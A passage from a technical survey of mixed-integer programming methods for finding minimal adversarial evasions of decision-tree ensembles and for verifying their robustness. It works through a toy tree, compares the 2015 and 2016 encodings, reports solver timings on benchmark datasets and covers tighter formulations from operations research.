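The ordering constraint is p₁ ≤ p₀ because p₁ belongs to the smaller threshold. The first feature starts at 0 and adds 0, 1 or 2 to the objective, depending on which of its three intervals it ends in, which gives the term 2 − p₀ − p₁. The second starts at 3 and adds 2 if it moves below 1, which gives 2p₂.

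Three threshold variables with one ordering constraint allow six patterns, so it is possible to list every case (guard values are left out of the costs):

| Changed input | p₀, p₁, p₂ | Score | L0 | L1 | Squared L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ < 1, x₁ ≥ 1 (original) | 1, 1, 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 ≤ x₀ < 2, x₁ ≥ 1 | 1, 0, 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₀ ≥ 2, x₁ ≥ 1 | 0, 0, 0 | +2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
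| x₀ < 1, x₁ < 1 | 1, 1, 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 ≤ x₀ < 2, x₁ < 1 | 1, 0, 1 | +1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| x₀ ≥ 2, x₁ < 1 | 0, 0, 1 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The minimum under L1 is 1, at the point (1, 3). Branch-and-bound gets there without the list.

The solver first drops the whole-number requirement. The relaxed program has its minimum at p₀ = p₁ = 5/7 and p₂ = 0, with leaf variables 3/7, 2/7, 0 and 2/7. The score is −6/7 + 2/7 + 4/7 = 0, just enough to pass, and the cost is 2 − 10/7 = 4/7. The relaxed input is spread over three leaves, and the positive contributions of the second and fourth cancel the negative contribution of the first.

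A short calculation shows that no relaxed solution is cheaper:

1. Substituting l₄ = 1 − l₁ − l₂ − l₃ into the misclassification constraint gives 4l₁ + l₂ + 3l₃ ≤ 2, and therefore 4l₁ + l₂ ≤ 2.
2. One seventh of p₁ ≤ p₀ plus six sevenths of p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂ gives p₁ ≤ p₀/7 + 6/7 − 6l₂/7.
3. Adding p₀ to both sides and replacing p₀ by l₁ + l₂ on the right gives p₀ + p₁ ≤ 6/7 + (2/7)(4l₁ + l₂).
4. By step 1, the right-hand side is at most 6/7 + 4/7 = 10/7, so the cost is at least 2 − 10/7 = 4/7.

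Solvers prove lower bounds in this way, by finding weights for the constraints that add up to a bound on the objective.

The solver now branches on p₁. If p₁ = 1, the ordering forces p₀ = 1, so l₃ and l₄ are 0. The constraint p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂ also forces l₂ = 0. Only l₁ is left, which gives a score of −2, so the branch has no solution. If p₁ = 0, then l₁ = 0 and the objective is 2 − p₀ + 2p₂, which is at least 1. Setting p₀ = 1, p₂ = 0 and l₂ = 1 reaches that bound with a score of +1. All the variables are integers, so the search ends after three linear programs.

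Branching on p₀ first would have taken five relaxations. With p₀ = 0, the relaxation gives an integer solution with objective value 2, which becomes the incumbent. With p₀ = 1, it gives an objective value of 2/3 at p₁ = 1/3, so the solver must also branch on p₁ before it finds the solution with value 1 and proves it optimal. In a program with thousands of threshold variables, the choice of branching variable can greatly change the number of relaxations the solver needs.

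The other distances change only the objective. Under L0 it is 1 − p₁ + p₂, and under squared L2 it is 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂. For L∞ the program minimizes b subject to 2 − p₀ − p₁ ≤ b and 2p₂ ≤ b. The minimum is 1 in each case, and the relaxed minima are 2/7 for L0, 2/3 for squared L2 and 4/7 for L∞. Branching on p₁ solves all three, because p₁ = 1 is infeasible whatever the objective.

Which solutions are optimal depends on the distance, though. Under L0, raising x₀ to 1 and raising it to 2 both count as one changed feature, so the solver may return either. Under L2, the move to 2 has four times the squared distance, so only the move to 1 is optimal. An L0-optimal evasion may therefore have an L2 distance of 2 even though an equally sparse evasion lies at distance 1.

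Adding a small multiple of the L1 costs to the L0 costs breaks the tie and keeps the program linear. With a weight of 0.01, the two moves have total costs of 1.01 and 1.02. The paper had found that hardening a model under one distance made it easier to evade under others, and one of the ICML reviewers asked whether an objective combining distances would avoid this. The encoding allows such an objective, since costs for several distances can be added interval by interval, and b can be added for L∞.

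The relaxation is fractional even for this one small tree. *Tight Mixed-Integer Optimization Formulations for Prescriptive Trees* (2023) gives an example of the same weakness in a closely related formulation, and operations researchers have since found stronger constraints.

### Unequal costs and impossible inputs

An attacker or a loan applicant can rarely change every feature with equal ease. Under L0, Kantchelian and colleagues allow a separate non-negative weight for each feature. The interval costs are much more flexible, because the derivation works for any numbers c_i. For example, raising a feature can cost more than lowering it, or a large change can cost less per unit than a small one. Fixing a feature's threshold variables at their original values freezes the feature. If a feature can only increase, as age does, it is enough to fix at 0 the variables of all thresholds at or below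 its current value.

Other constraints concern combinations of features. Many datasets represent a category, such as employment status, by several binary features of which exactly one is 1. Without further constraints, the solver could return an applicant who is both employed and retired. Let p_i be the threshold variable for x_i < 0.5. In a valid input, all but one of the K features are 0, so Kantchelian and colleagues add

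p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K = K − 1.

Under L0, switching from one category to another then counts as two changes, because one feature drops to 0 and another rises to 1. Giving each of these features a weight of ½ makes the switch count as one.

Constraints on actual values are harder to add because the program no longer has variables for them. Suppose a loan model uses both the monthly and the yearly repayment. The yearly repayment must be twelve times the monthly one, but the threshold variables for the two features are independent, so the solver could choose a monthly repayment above 500 and a yearly repayment below 5,000. *Tight Mixed-Integer Optimization Formulations for Prescriptive Trees* lists the need for additional constraints as a drawback of representing features only by their splits.

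*Tree ensemble kernels for Bayesian optimization with known constraints over mixed-feature spaces* (2022) deals with it by bringing the feature values back and linking them to the active splits. One way to write such a link, for a feature with range x_min to x_max, is

x′ ≥ x_min + Σ (τ_i − τ_{i−1})(1 − p_i),
x′ ≤ x_max − Σ (τ_{i+1} − τ_i) p_i,

with τ₀ = x_min, τ_{K+1} = x_max and both sums running from 1 to K. The right-hand sides are the two ends of the chosen interval. For the first feature of the two-tree model, with a range of 0 to 10, the pattern p₅ = 0 and p₈ = 1 gives 5 ≤ x′ ≤ 8. (To keep x′ strictly below the upper threshold, a guard value is again necessary.)

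The fixed coefficients c_i may then be too low. If the yearly repayment has to match the monthly one, the point of an interval closest to the original value may not be available, and c_i is only a lower bound on the distance moved. Getting the exact distance requires distance variables like those in the preprint. The encoding therefore works best when features can vary independently, as pixels can. Kantchelian and colleagues cite this independence as one reason for testing on images of digits.

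### The same variables in other problems

Mišić (2017), in *Optimization of Tree Ensembles*, reached nearly the same constraints while solving a different problem. He wanted to choose the inputs that maximize an ensemble's prediction, such as the prices that bring in the most revenue or the molecule with the highest predicted activity. His program has ordered threshold variables, one active leaf per tree, and the same two inequalities at each split. The evasion program instead minimizes the distance and puts the prediction in a constraint. Two groups had already put a tree ensemble's prediction into an integer program as a constraint, so Mišić's description of tree ensemble optimization as a new problem in both machine learning and operations research holds only for the prediction as an objective.

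The two programs share most of their constraints, so improvements to one often carry over to the other. *Tree ensemble kernels for Bayesian optimization with known constraints over mixed-feature spaces* builds on Mišić's version and points to open-source implementations in the packages ENTMOOT and OMLT.

*Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) uses similar variables to remove trees from a boosted ensemble without changing its predictions. It searches for inputs on which the original and pruned ensembles differ, a problem the paper notes is closely similar to evasion. Its threshold variables record whether the input is above a threshold, so their ordering is the reverse of that in the 2016 encoding.

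In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built on the 2016 encoding to search for three inputs instead of one. They define a glitch as a place where a small, steady increase in one feature makes the output jump and then jump back. For example, an admissions model might reject applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65. They report solving most cases within about an hour and a half, for ensembles of up to 1,000 trees, depth 8 and hundreds of features.

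### How large the program is

For |T| full trees of depth J, the 2016 program has at most |T|(2^J − 1) threshold variables and |T|2^J leaf variables. There are two constraints per internal node, one per tree for the sum of the leaf variables, one for misclassification, and fewer ordering constraints than thresholds. Altogether this makes at most 3|T|2^J − 2|T| constraints. For 1,000 trees of depth 4 and 784 pixels, the L1 programs compare as follows:

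| | 2015 preprint, at most | 2016 paper, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0/1 variables | 31,000 | 15,000 |
| Continuous variables | 1,568 | 16,000 |
| All variables | 32,568 | 31,000 |
| Constraints | 111,569 | 46,000 |

L∞ adds one variable and 784 constraints to either program. The 2016 program has about as many variables as the preprint's, but the solver has fewer than half as many to branch on. It also has fewer than half as many constraints. In the preprint, each leaf needed a constraint for every test on its path, so deeper trees had more constraints per leaf. The 2016 program has about three constraints per leaf at any depth, although those near the root are long because they include many leaves. For 1,000 trees of depth ten, the maximum number of constraints drops from about 13 million to about 3 million.

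Size alone does not reliably predict how hard a problem is to solve. The solver had not finished on the hardened digit model after a day. That model has trees of depth up to 6, which allows for about 127,000 variables and 190,000 constraints, only about four times as many as for the original model.

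## 2016 to 2019: how solving time grows with trees, depth and features

Kantchelian and colleagues tested their programs on only one task, telling handwritten 2s from 6s. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of scanned digits, with each pixel's 256 gray levels scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They attacked 100 of the 1,990 test images, all of which every model in the comparison had classified correctly.

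Besides the boosted model of 1,000 trees of depth 4, the 2016 paper includes a random forest of 80 trees. They compared the ensembles with five other models:

- two linear classifiers, which differ in how training penalizes large weights;
- a convex polytope machine, which gives each class the highest score among thirty linear classifiers;
- a neural network with three hidden layers;
- an RBF-SVM, which scores an input by its similarity to selected training examples.

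The boosted trees were among the most accurate models. In the preprint, their error rate was practically the same as that of the RBF-SVM and the polytope machine, slightly lower than the neural network's, and much lower than the linear classifiers'. But the tree ensembles ranked last for robustness under all four distances.

That ranking compares the trees more reliably with some models than with others. The solver found the exact smallest evasion for the linear classifiers, and for the polytope machine under L0, L1 and L∞. Kantchelian and colleagues had no exact method for the neural network and the RBF-SVM. They used gradient descent, which finds an evading instance but not necessarily the closest one, so their figures for these two models are only upper bounds on r*. This biases the comparison against the trees, whose figures are exact minimums. A stronger attack on the neural network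 could narrow the gap or reverse the order. The preprint reports no L0 attacks on the neural network or the RBF-SVM, so its L0 ranking omits them.

The choice of images probably makes every model look harder to evade than it is. An image that even a weak linear classifier gets right is likely to be clear, so the typical r* over the whole test set may be smaller.

### Why the digit model was so easy to evade

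Part of the explanation is the position of the trees' thresholds. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) trained boosted trees of depth 4 on the same two digits. In the normally trained model, most thresholds were very close to 0 or 1. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1, so a tiny change can often move a pixel across a threshold. In trees trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, almost all the thresholds were between 0.3 and 0.7.

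With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, an attacker could make the normal model misclassify 89.6% of the test images and the robust model 3.8%. Both figures include images that the model gets wrong without any change. Test error without an attack rose only from 0.4% for the normal model to 0.7% for the robust one.

Thresholds near common pixel values make a model easier to evade under L1, L2 and L∞, where small changes add little to the distance. They matter less under L0, which ignores the size of each change. A model can therefore improve under one distance and get worse under another, as happened when Kantchelian and colleagues retrained their model in 2015. Sixty rounds of retraining on evading instances raised the median minimal evasion under L0 from 8 pixels to 30, about twice the figure for the polytope machine. The retrained models also tended to make fewer errors on the test set. But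 the final model was significantly easier to evade than the original under L1, L2 and L∞, probably because the attacks used for retraining limited the number of pixels changed but not the size of each change. Training on the resulting images would then do little to move the model's thresholds away from common pixel values.

The gain was not steady, either. The first few rounds produced models that were easier to evade even under L0.

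### A hardened model that the solver could not finish

The solver had not finished on the 2016 paper's hardened model after a day on six cores, so the published distances for that model are only upper bounds on the true minima. Comparing them with the original model's exact minima may overstate how much the hardening helped.

Chen and colleagues later tested another robustly trained model for 2s and 6s, also with 1,000 trees and depth up to 6. Under L∞, the solver took an average of 91.5 seconds per image to find the exact r*. Three years of progress in solvers and computers may have helped, but it is hard to see how that alone could cut the time from more than a day to 91.5 seconds. The two models were trained by different methods, and the way the trees fit together probably matters as much as their number and depth.

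### Solving times in 2019

Chen and colleagues provide the widest set of timings from this period. They used the 2016 program as an exact reference for a faster method of computing lower bounds, and their tables also include a fast attack. They covered ten classification tasks from nine public datasets, with MNIST used both in full and as 2s against 6s. All the models are boosted ensembles trained with XGBoost. The features are scaled between 0 and 1, and the distance is L∞. Most averages cover 500 test examples, but those for runs of several minutes or more cover only 50.

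For the normally trained models, the averages were as follows:

| Task | Features | Classes | Trees | Maximum depth | Test examples | Average exact solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 500 | 0.012 s |
| diabetes | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5 | 500 | 0.061 s |
| cod-rna | 8 | 2 | not listed | not listed | 500 | 0.485 s |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 2 | 60 | 8 | 500 | 4.64 s |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 784 | 2 | 1,000 | 4 | 500 | 23.0 s |
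| webspam | 254 | 2 | 100 | 8 | 500 | 47.2 s |
| covtype | 54 | 7 | 80 | 8 | 50 | 355 s |
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 200 | 8 | 50 | 367 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 10 | 200 | 8 | 50 | 1,150 s |
| HIGGS | 28 | 2 | 300 | 8 | 50 | 68 min |

These solving times depend on the solvers, computers and encoding of the time, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the times themselves. The slowest model took 340,000 times as long as the fastest.

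The number of features is a poor predictor of solving time. The model for HIGGS, a particle physics dataset, has only 28 features but was by far the slowest to solve, while the model for 2s and 6s has 784 features and took 23 seconds.

The covtype model's 80 trees can't be divided evenly among its seven classes, so for models with more than two classes the table probably gives the number of trees per class. A program that compares two classes would then contain 160 trees for covtype and 400 for MNIST. Each MNIST image also has nine target classes. If the average time covers nine programs solved one after another, each took about 41 seconds for MNIST and about two minutes for Fashion-MNIST. HIGGS has two classes and needs only one program per example, so the gap in time per program between it and the image models would be wider than the table shows.

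No two rows differ only in the number of trees, but Chen and colleagues varied that number alone in a model for the ijcnn1 dataset. The integer program took much longer than their lower-bound method, and its solving time grew faster as they added trees. One dataset cannot establish a general growth rate, and they did no similar experiment for depth or the number of features.

The averages also don't show how much solving time varies between examples. In 2015, solving times for one digit model ranged from a few seconds to half an hour. When computing r* for a whole test set, a few examples are likely to take up much of the total time.

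Even at average solving times, hundreds of examples could take weeks. At 68 minutes each, 50 HIGGS examples take more than two days, and 500 would have taken 24 days. The robustly trained MNIST model averaged 615 seconds per example, so the 10,000 test images would take one machine 71 days.

### Dropping the whole-number requirement saved little time

An obvious way to save time is to solve only the LP relaxation and accept its optimum as a lower bound on r*. Chen and colleagues tried this on every model. These are the results for the four slowest tasks, again with normal training:

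| Task | Time, exact | Time, relaxed | r*, exact | Lower bound, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 355 s | 154 s | 0.028 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 367 s | 332 s | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,150 s | 898 s | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| HIGGS | 68 min | 50 min | 0.0028 | 0.00035 |

The relaxation cut the time by more than half for covtype but by only a tenth for MNIST. Its bounds were far too low, ranging across all ten tasks from an eighth of the true minimum for HIGGS to about half for cod-rna. They were mostly worse for robustly trained models; on MNIST, the bound was only 0.019, while the true minimum averaged 0.264.

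The relaxed programs are slow to solve because they are still very large. The HIGGS program can have about 153,000 variables and 230,000 constraints, according to the size formulas for the 2016 encoding.

Branching, which is often blamed for long solving times, may account for only a small part of the time in these exact runs. One relaxation of the MNIST program takes 332 seconds, and the exact solution takes 367. The difference doesn't measure branching time exactly, because a solver can use the whole-number requirement to simplify a program before it starts, and it loses this advantage when it solves the relaxation alone. Still, the table is weak evidence of an exponential search. The hardened digit model, where the solver kept opening branches for a day, is a much clearer case.

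### Asking a yes-or-no question instead

Andriushchenko and Hein found a more effective shortcut. They wanted to know what share of test examples an attacker could make a model misclassify by changing each feature by at most ε. This requires knowing whether r* is at most ε for each example, but not its exact value. They therefore moved the distance from the 2016 program's objective to a constraint, so the solver only had to decide whether a solution existed. This made the computation about a hundred times faster on average.

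The gain arises partly because the new question lets the solver stop at the first evading instance it finds, without proving that no other is closer. Fixing ε also helps, because a feature then cannot cross any threshold farther than ε from its original value, so the variables for those thresholds become constants.

The faster version made it possible to check full test sets, although the largest ones still took days. Some of the results for robustly trained models were:

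| Task | Boosting rounds | Maximum depth | Test examples | Total time | Time per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 88 | 4 | 1,990 | 2.6 min | 0.08 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 52 | 30 | 10,000 | 3.3 days | 29 s |
| MNIST | 37 | 30 | 10,000 | 5.5 days | 48 s |

(In each round, training adds one tree, or one per class if there are more than two classes. Trees of depth 30 are much smaller than their depth suggests, because each leaf had to contain at least 100 training examples.)

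One can still find r* by repeating the question with different values of ε. If the first answer shows that r* lies between 0 and 1, the next question uses ε = 0.5, and each further answer halves the remaining interval. Ten halvings reduce it to about a thousandth of its original width. If each question took a hundredth of the time needed to minimize the distance directly, ten questions would still be ten times faster. The actual saving may be smaller, because the questions are hardest when ε is just below r*, where the solver has to prove that no evading instance exists within ε although one lies slightly farther away.

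### What makes a program hard

Depth has the simplest effect, since each additional level can double the number of leaves. With depth 8, the 100 trees for webspam can have 25,600 leaves and the 300 trees for HIGGS can have 76,800. The HIGGS program is therefore up to about three times as large, but it took 86 times as long. (Actual trees may be smaller, since training stops splitting a node when there is little to gain.)

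The number of distinct thresholds per feature helps explain this difference. The HIGGS trees can contain 76,500 tests on 28 features, or about 2,700 per feature, compared with about 19 per pixel for the original digit model. A pixel with 256 gray levels also can't have more than 255 thresholds that matter, however many trees the model has. With more thresholds, the solver has more intervals to choose from for each feature, and each choice affects more trees. Solving time for the 2015 interval program also seemed to depend on the number of intervals.

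Difficulty also depends on how the leaf boxes of different trees overlap. If no two trees tested the same feature, any leaf of one tree would be compatible with any leaf of another. Under L∞, one could then find the highest score within distance ε by adding up the values of the best reachable leaf in each tree. If very few boxes overlapped, a program could list every possible combination of leaves. In real ensembles, the boxes overlap enough to allow an enormous number of combinations, but the trees share enough features that the best leaf in one tree often rules out the best leaf in another.

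The last factor is the distance to the decision boundary, which may also explain the slow runs on the retrained models of 2015. When r* is larger, the solver has more combinations to rule out. The robustly trained models of Chen and colleagues offer a rough test of this idea, because their average r* was higher than that of the normal models on all ten tasks:

| Task | r*, robust ÷ normal | Solving time, robust ÷ normal |
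|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 | 1.7 |
| webspam | 20 | 1.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| HIGGS | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| diabetes | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| breast-cancer | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| covtype | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| cod-rna | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| ijcnn1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Robust models took longer to solve than normal ones on all four tasks where r* grew more than fivefold, and less time on the other six, except for cod-rna. So robust training does not in itself make a model harder to solve, but a large increase in r* seems to. Robust training also changes the whole structure of the trees, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of r*. The robust model for 2s and 6s was also deeper than the normal one, which probably accounts for part of its fourfold increase in solving time.

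A problem can still be hard when r* is small. The average r* for HIGGS is only 0.0028, but if each feature had 2,700 thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 15 of them would lie within that distance of the feature's value. Each feature would then have 16 intervals within reach, and the 28 features together would have 16²⁸, or about 5 × 10³³, combinations.

### Leaf boxes as a graph

All these explanations rest on measurements of particular models. What one can prove about the growth is more general but much less precise.

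For a single tree under L∞, the linear-time method visits each node once. On the way down, it tracks the largest change needed so far. Following the branch that the original input would take leaves this maximum unchanged. Taking the other branch requires moving the tested feature to the threshold, which raises the maximum if the move is larger than all earlier ones. At each leaf of the other class, the algorithm compares the maximum with the smallest one found so far.

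Chen and colleagues represent an ensemble as a graph. Each leaf of each tree is a node, and an edge joins two nodes if their leaf boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so no edge joins them. To check a distance ε, they first delete every leaf whose box the input cannot reach with changes of at most ε. They then look at cliques, which are sets of nodes in which every pair is joined. If every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, all the boxes share a common point, so a clique with one leaf from each tree corresponds to an actual input. The model is robust at distance ε if no such clique has leaf values that add up to a prediction of the other class.

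The two-tree model from the introduction gives a small example. Its first tree has the leaves A (x₁ < 5, value −2), B (x₁ ≥ 5 and x₂ < 7, value −1) and C (x₁ ≥ 5 and x₂ ≥ 7, value +2). The second has D (x₁ < 8, value −1) and E (x₁ ≥ 8, value +2). Every pair of leaves from different trees overlaps except A and E. For the input (2, 3) and ε = 3.9, the first feature can reach at most 5.9 and the second at most 6.9. That eliminates C and E, and the remaining cliques, A–D and B–D, have scores of −3 and −2. At ε = 4, C becomes reachable, and C–D has a score of +1. So r* is 4 under L∞, as before.

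To list all the cliques, the algorithm starts with two trees and finds every pair of overlapping leaves. The overlap of two boxes is also a box, so each pair can serve as a leaf of a merged tree. The algorithm then merges this tree with the third tree, and continues until it has included every tree. It discards impossible combinations early, which saves a lot of work if few boxes overlap.

For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues prove that exact verification takes

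min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)}

steps, where O(…) leaves out constant factors. The first term counts the ways to choose one leaf from each tree. The second uses the geometry of the boxes. The ensemble has at most Kn boxes, and each has two ends along every feature, which makes 2Kn ends per feature. The region that a set of overlapping boxes has in common starts and stops at such ends, which limits how many different regions there can be.

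If the number of trees is fixed, the first term is polynomial in the number of leaves. If the number of features is fixed, the second is polynomial in the number of trees and leaves. But when trees and features both increase, the bound grows exponentially. For the models in the timing experiments, using their maximum depths, the two terms come to roughly:

| Task | n^K | (2Kn)^d | Measured time of the integer program |
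|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 10⁷ | 10²⁷ | 0.012 s |
| diabetes | 10³⁰ | 10²⁵ | 0.061 s |
| ijcnn1 | 10¹⁴⁴ | 10⁹⁹ | 4.64 s |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 10¹²⁰⁴ | 10³⁵³² | 23.0 s |
| webspam | 10²⁴¹ | 10¹¹⁹⁶ | 47.2 s |
| HIGGS | 10⁷²² | 10¹⁴⁵ | 68 min |

The bound is almost useless for predicting actual solving times. Its smaller term is more than a thousand orders of magnitude larger for the digit model than for HIGGS, yet the solver finished the digit model 177 times faster. This is possible because the theorem limits the worst-case work of one particular method, while branch-and-bound is a different method that can discard most combinations without examining them. NP-hardness is also a worst-case result and does not determine how hard any one of these models is.

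### Boosted stumps, an easy special case

Andriushchenko and Hein give an exact method for ensembles of stumps (single-test trees) under L∞ that needs no solver. Each feature contributes separately to the score, and L∞ lets each one change by up to ε regardless of the others, so one can find each feature's worst contribution on its own and add them up. If the total still has the original sign, no change of at most ε flips the class. For T stumps this check takes O(T log T) steps, mostly to sort the thresholds.

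The worst possible score changes only when ε becomes large enough to reach another threshold, which happens at at most T values of ε. To find the minimal evasion, the algorithm tries these values in increasing order and stops at the first one that flips the class. This takes O(T² log T) steps in total.

As an example, take the input (2, 3) and three stumps:

- −2 if x₁ < 5, otherwise +1;
- −1 if x₂ < 7, otherwise +1;
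- −1 if x₁ < 8, otherwise +1.

The original score is −4, and the thresholds lie at distances 3, 4 and 6. With ε = 3, the first stump can switch, which raises the score to −1. With ε = 4, the second can switch as well, and the score becomes +1. So r* is 4, and the algorithm doesn't need to check distance 6. A binary search would need fewer checks, because a larger ε can only help the attacker. For 300 stumps, it would need about nine checks instead of up to 300.

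The stump method was 45 to 5,655 times faster than a general solver at checking a fixed ε. For a model with 274 stumps that distinguishes 1s from 5s, it checked all 2,027 test images in 0.14 seconds, while the solver took 37.7 seconds. Stumps are somewhat less accurate because they cannot represent interactions between features. With normal training, boosted stumps misclassified 1.7% of the 2s and 6s in the test set, compared with 0.4% for trees of depth 4.

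The method depends on both the use of stumps and the choice of distance. In a tree with two or more tests, the output can depend on several features at once, so the score no longer splits into a separate contribution from each feature. Under L1 or L2, the shared limit on total distance makes the problem hard even for stumps, and the proof by Wang and colleagues extends to every Lp distance with p positive and finite.

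Verification can be hard even when different trees hardly interfere with one another, because they share the attacker's limit on total change. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) studies large-spread ensembles, in which different trees place their thresholds for the same feature so far apart that a limited change to the feature cannot affect more than one tree. This removes the conflicts between trees that make ordinary ensembles hard, but verification remains NP-hard under L0, L1 and L2. The proof starts from the subset sum problem, which asks whether some subset of given positive numbers adds up to a target. Each number becomes a tree, and the attacker's limit and the score needed to flip the class both equal the target. An evasion then exists exactly when some subset of the numbers adds up to the target.

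This hardness is milder than that of ordinary ensembles. The paper also gives pseudo-polynomial algorithms based on the packing problem. Their running time grows polynomially with the values of the numbers involved, rather than with their number of digits, so they are fast when the numbers are small.

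## 2017 to 2024: tighter encodings from operations research

All correct encodings of an ensemble have the same optimum, but one can take a thousand times longer to solve than another. Branch-and-bound solves one relaxation per branch, so the total time depends on how many branches it visits and how long each relaxation takes. A tight relaxation lets the solver discard branches early, and fewer 0/1 variables give it less to branch on. Fewer and shorter constraints make each relaxation faster to solve. These aims can conflict because the inequalities that tighten a relaxation also make it larger.

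Operations researchers have worked on all three since 2017, mostly with other problems in mind than evasion.

### An inequality missing from the toy tree

The one-tree example that Kantchelian and colleagues use to illustrate their encoding shows that correct constraints can be loose. The root tests x₀ < 2, with variable p₀. If true, the tree tests x₀ < 1 (variable p₁) and ends in a leaf with value −2 (l₁) or +1 (l₂). Otherwise, it tests x₁ < 1 (variable p₂) and ends in a leaf with value −1 (l₃) or +2 (l₄). The minimal evasion from the input (0, 3) has an L1 distance of 1, but the relaxation gives a bound of only 4/7.

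The tree tests x₀ twice. A value below 1 is also below 2, so when p₁ = 1, l₁ is the only possible leaf. The 2016 program includes l₁ ≤ p₁ but not the reverse, p₁ ≤ l₁. Whole-number solutions satisfy the reverse inequality, but the relaxed optimum violates it, with p₁ = 5/7 and l₁ = 3/7.

Adding p₁ ≤ l₁ makes the two variables equal, and the cost is then at least 2 − 2l₁ − l₂. The misclassification constraint implies 4l₁ + l₂ ≤ 2, and the leaf variables add up to 1, so l₁ + l₂ ≤ 1. Adding one third of the first inequality to two thirds of the second gives 2l₁ + l₂ ≤ 4/3. The cost is therefore at least 2/3, and the solver reaches this value at l₁ = 1/3 and l₂ = 2/3. Adding p₁ ≤ l₁ raises the relaxed minimum from 2/7 to 1/2 under L0 and from 4/7 to 2/3 under L∞, but leaves it at 2/3 under squared L2.

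The bound is still below 1 because of the misclassification constraint. The relaxed solution is a weighted average of two valid inputs. The original input, with score −2 and cost 0, has weight 1/3, and (1, 3), with score +1 and cost 1, has weight 2/3. The average score is 0, which satisfies the constraint, and the average cost is 2/3. Inequalities that describe only the tree cannot exclude this average because they must allow both inputs.

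Closing the gap requires an inequality that also uses the misclassification constraint. This is easy with a single tree, because the active leaf must have a non-negative value, so setting l₁ = l₃ = 0 raises the bound to 1. With hundreds of trees, other leaves can offset almost any negative one, so a solver can rarely rule out a leaf this way.

### Mišić's program and its relaxation

Mišić's program for maximizing an ensemble's prediction describes the trees with the same variables and split inequalities as the 2016 encoding. It also uses inequalities at the root, where the 2016 paper has equalities, but the two are equivalent because all of a tree's leaves lie below its root and their variables add up to 1. Mišić treats categorical features more directly, with one 0/1 variable per category, so a split can send any group of categories to one side.

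He also explains why he uses threshold variables instead of interval variables, although the two are interchangeable in a relaxation. If a feature has 20 intervals, fixing an interval variable at 0 leaves 19 of them. Fixing the middle threshold variable leaves 10 in either branch, so the search tree is more balanced.

Mišić's main result on relaxations is that linking leaves to tests by summing the leaves below each split, as in the 2016 encoding, gives a relaxation at least as tight as constraining each leaf separately, as in the 2015 preprint. Both of the programs he compares use the same ordered threshold variables, so any difference in tightness comes from the leaf constraints.

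The difference was enormous in his experiments, which looked for the input with the highest prediction in random forests of 10 to 500 trees. For 500 trees, the results were as follows:

| Dataset | Features | Thresholds | Leaves | Relaxation above true maximum, summed leaves | Relaxation above true maximum, separate leaves | Solving time, summed leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| permeability | 1,069 | 2,138 | 30,443 | 0.0% | 610% | 2.7 s |
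| solubility | 228 | 9,646 | 159,639 | 0.0% | 501% | 178 s |
| concrete | 8 | 13,988 | 145,262 | 2.2% | 6,653% | 847 s |
| red wine | 11 | 3,981 | 162,936 | 4.5% | 12,032% | 1,160 s |

The program with separate leaf constraints finished within 30 minutes for only two of the 20 forests, both with ten trees. It took 215 seconds on one of them, compared with 0.1 seconds for the program with sums.

These small gaps do not carry over to evasion. Chen and colleagues used the 2016 constraints to minimize L∞ distance, and their relaxed bounds were only between an eighth and a half of the true minimum. Mišić's problem has no misclassification constraint, so averaging a good leaf with a bad one in the same tree does not improve a relaxed solution. In evasion, such averages can satisfy that constraint while the objective counts only part of a change, as in the toy tree.

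### Adding constraints only when they are needed

An ensemble with many deep trees has a huge number of split inequalities, but a single input reaches only one path in each tree. Mišić's split constraint generation takes advantage of this:

1. The solver starts with only some of the split inequalities and finds a candidate with whole-number threshold variables.
2. For each tree, the method follows the candidate's path from the root. At each split, it checks that no leaf on the other side is active.
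3. If it finds one, it adds the inequality that forbids this, and the solver continues.

Mišić proves that checking the splits on the path is enough. In a full tree of depth 5, that means five splits instead of 31.

His other method, Benders decomposition, removes the leaf variables from the main program. Once the threshold variables are fixed, each tree's output can be computed separately. The main program therefore keeps a single variable θ per tree for its output, and the method adds upper limits on θ during the search.

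For the toy tree, the original input has p₀ = p₁ = 1 and reaches the leaf worth −2. The corresponding limit is

θ ≤ −2 + 4(1 − p₀) + 3(1 − p₁).

If the root's test changes, the best leaf on the other side is worth +2, which is 4 more than −2. If only the inner test changes, the output rises by 3. Mišić gives a formula for these coefficients, so the method doesn't need to solve a linear program for each tree. The same idea would work for evasion, with the misclassification constraint applied to the sum of the θs. In the toy example, this limit alone reproduces the 2016 program's relaxed bound of 4/7.

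For the concrete forest of 500 trees, split generation reduced the time from 847 seconds to 32, and Benders decomposition reduced it to 37.5. The gain for red wine was smaller, from 1,160 seconds to 788 with split generation and 642 with Benders decomposition. On a red wine forest of 100 trees, split generation was slightly slower than solving the full program.

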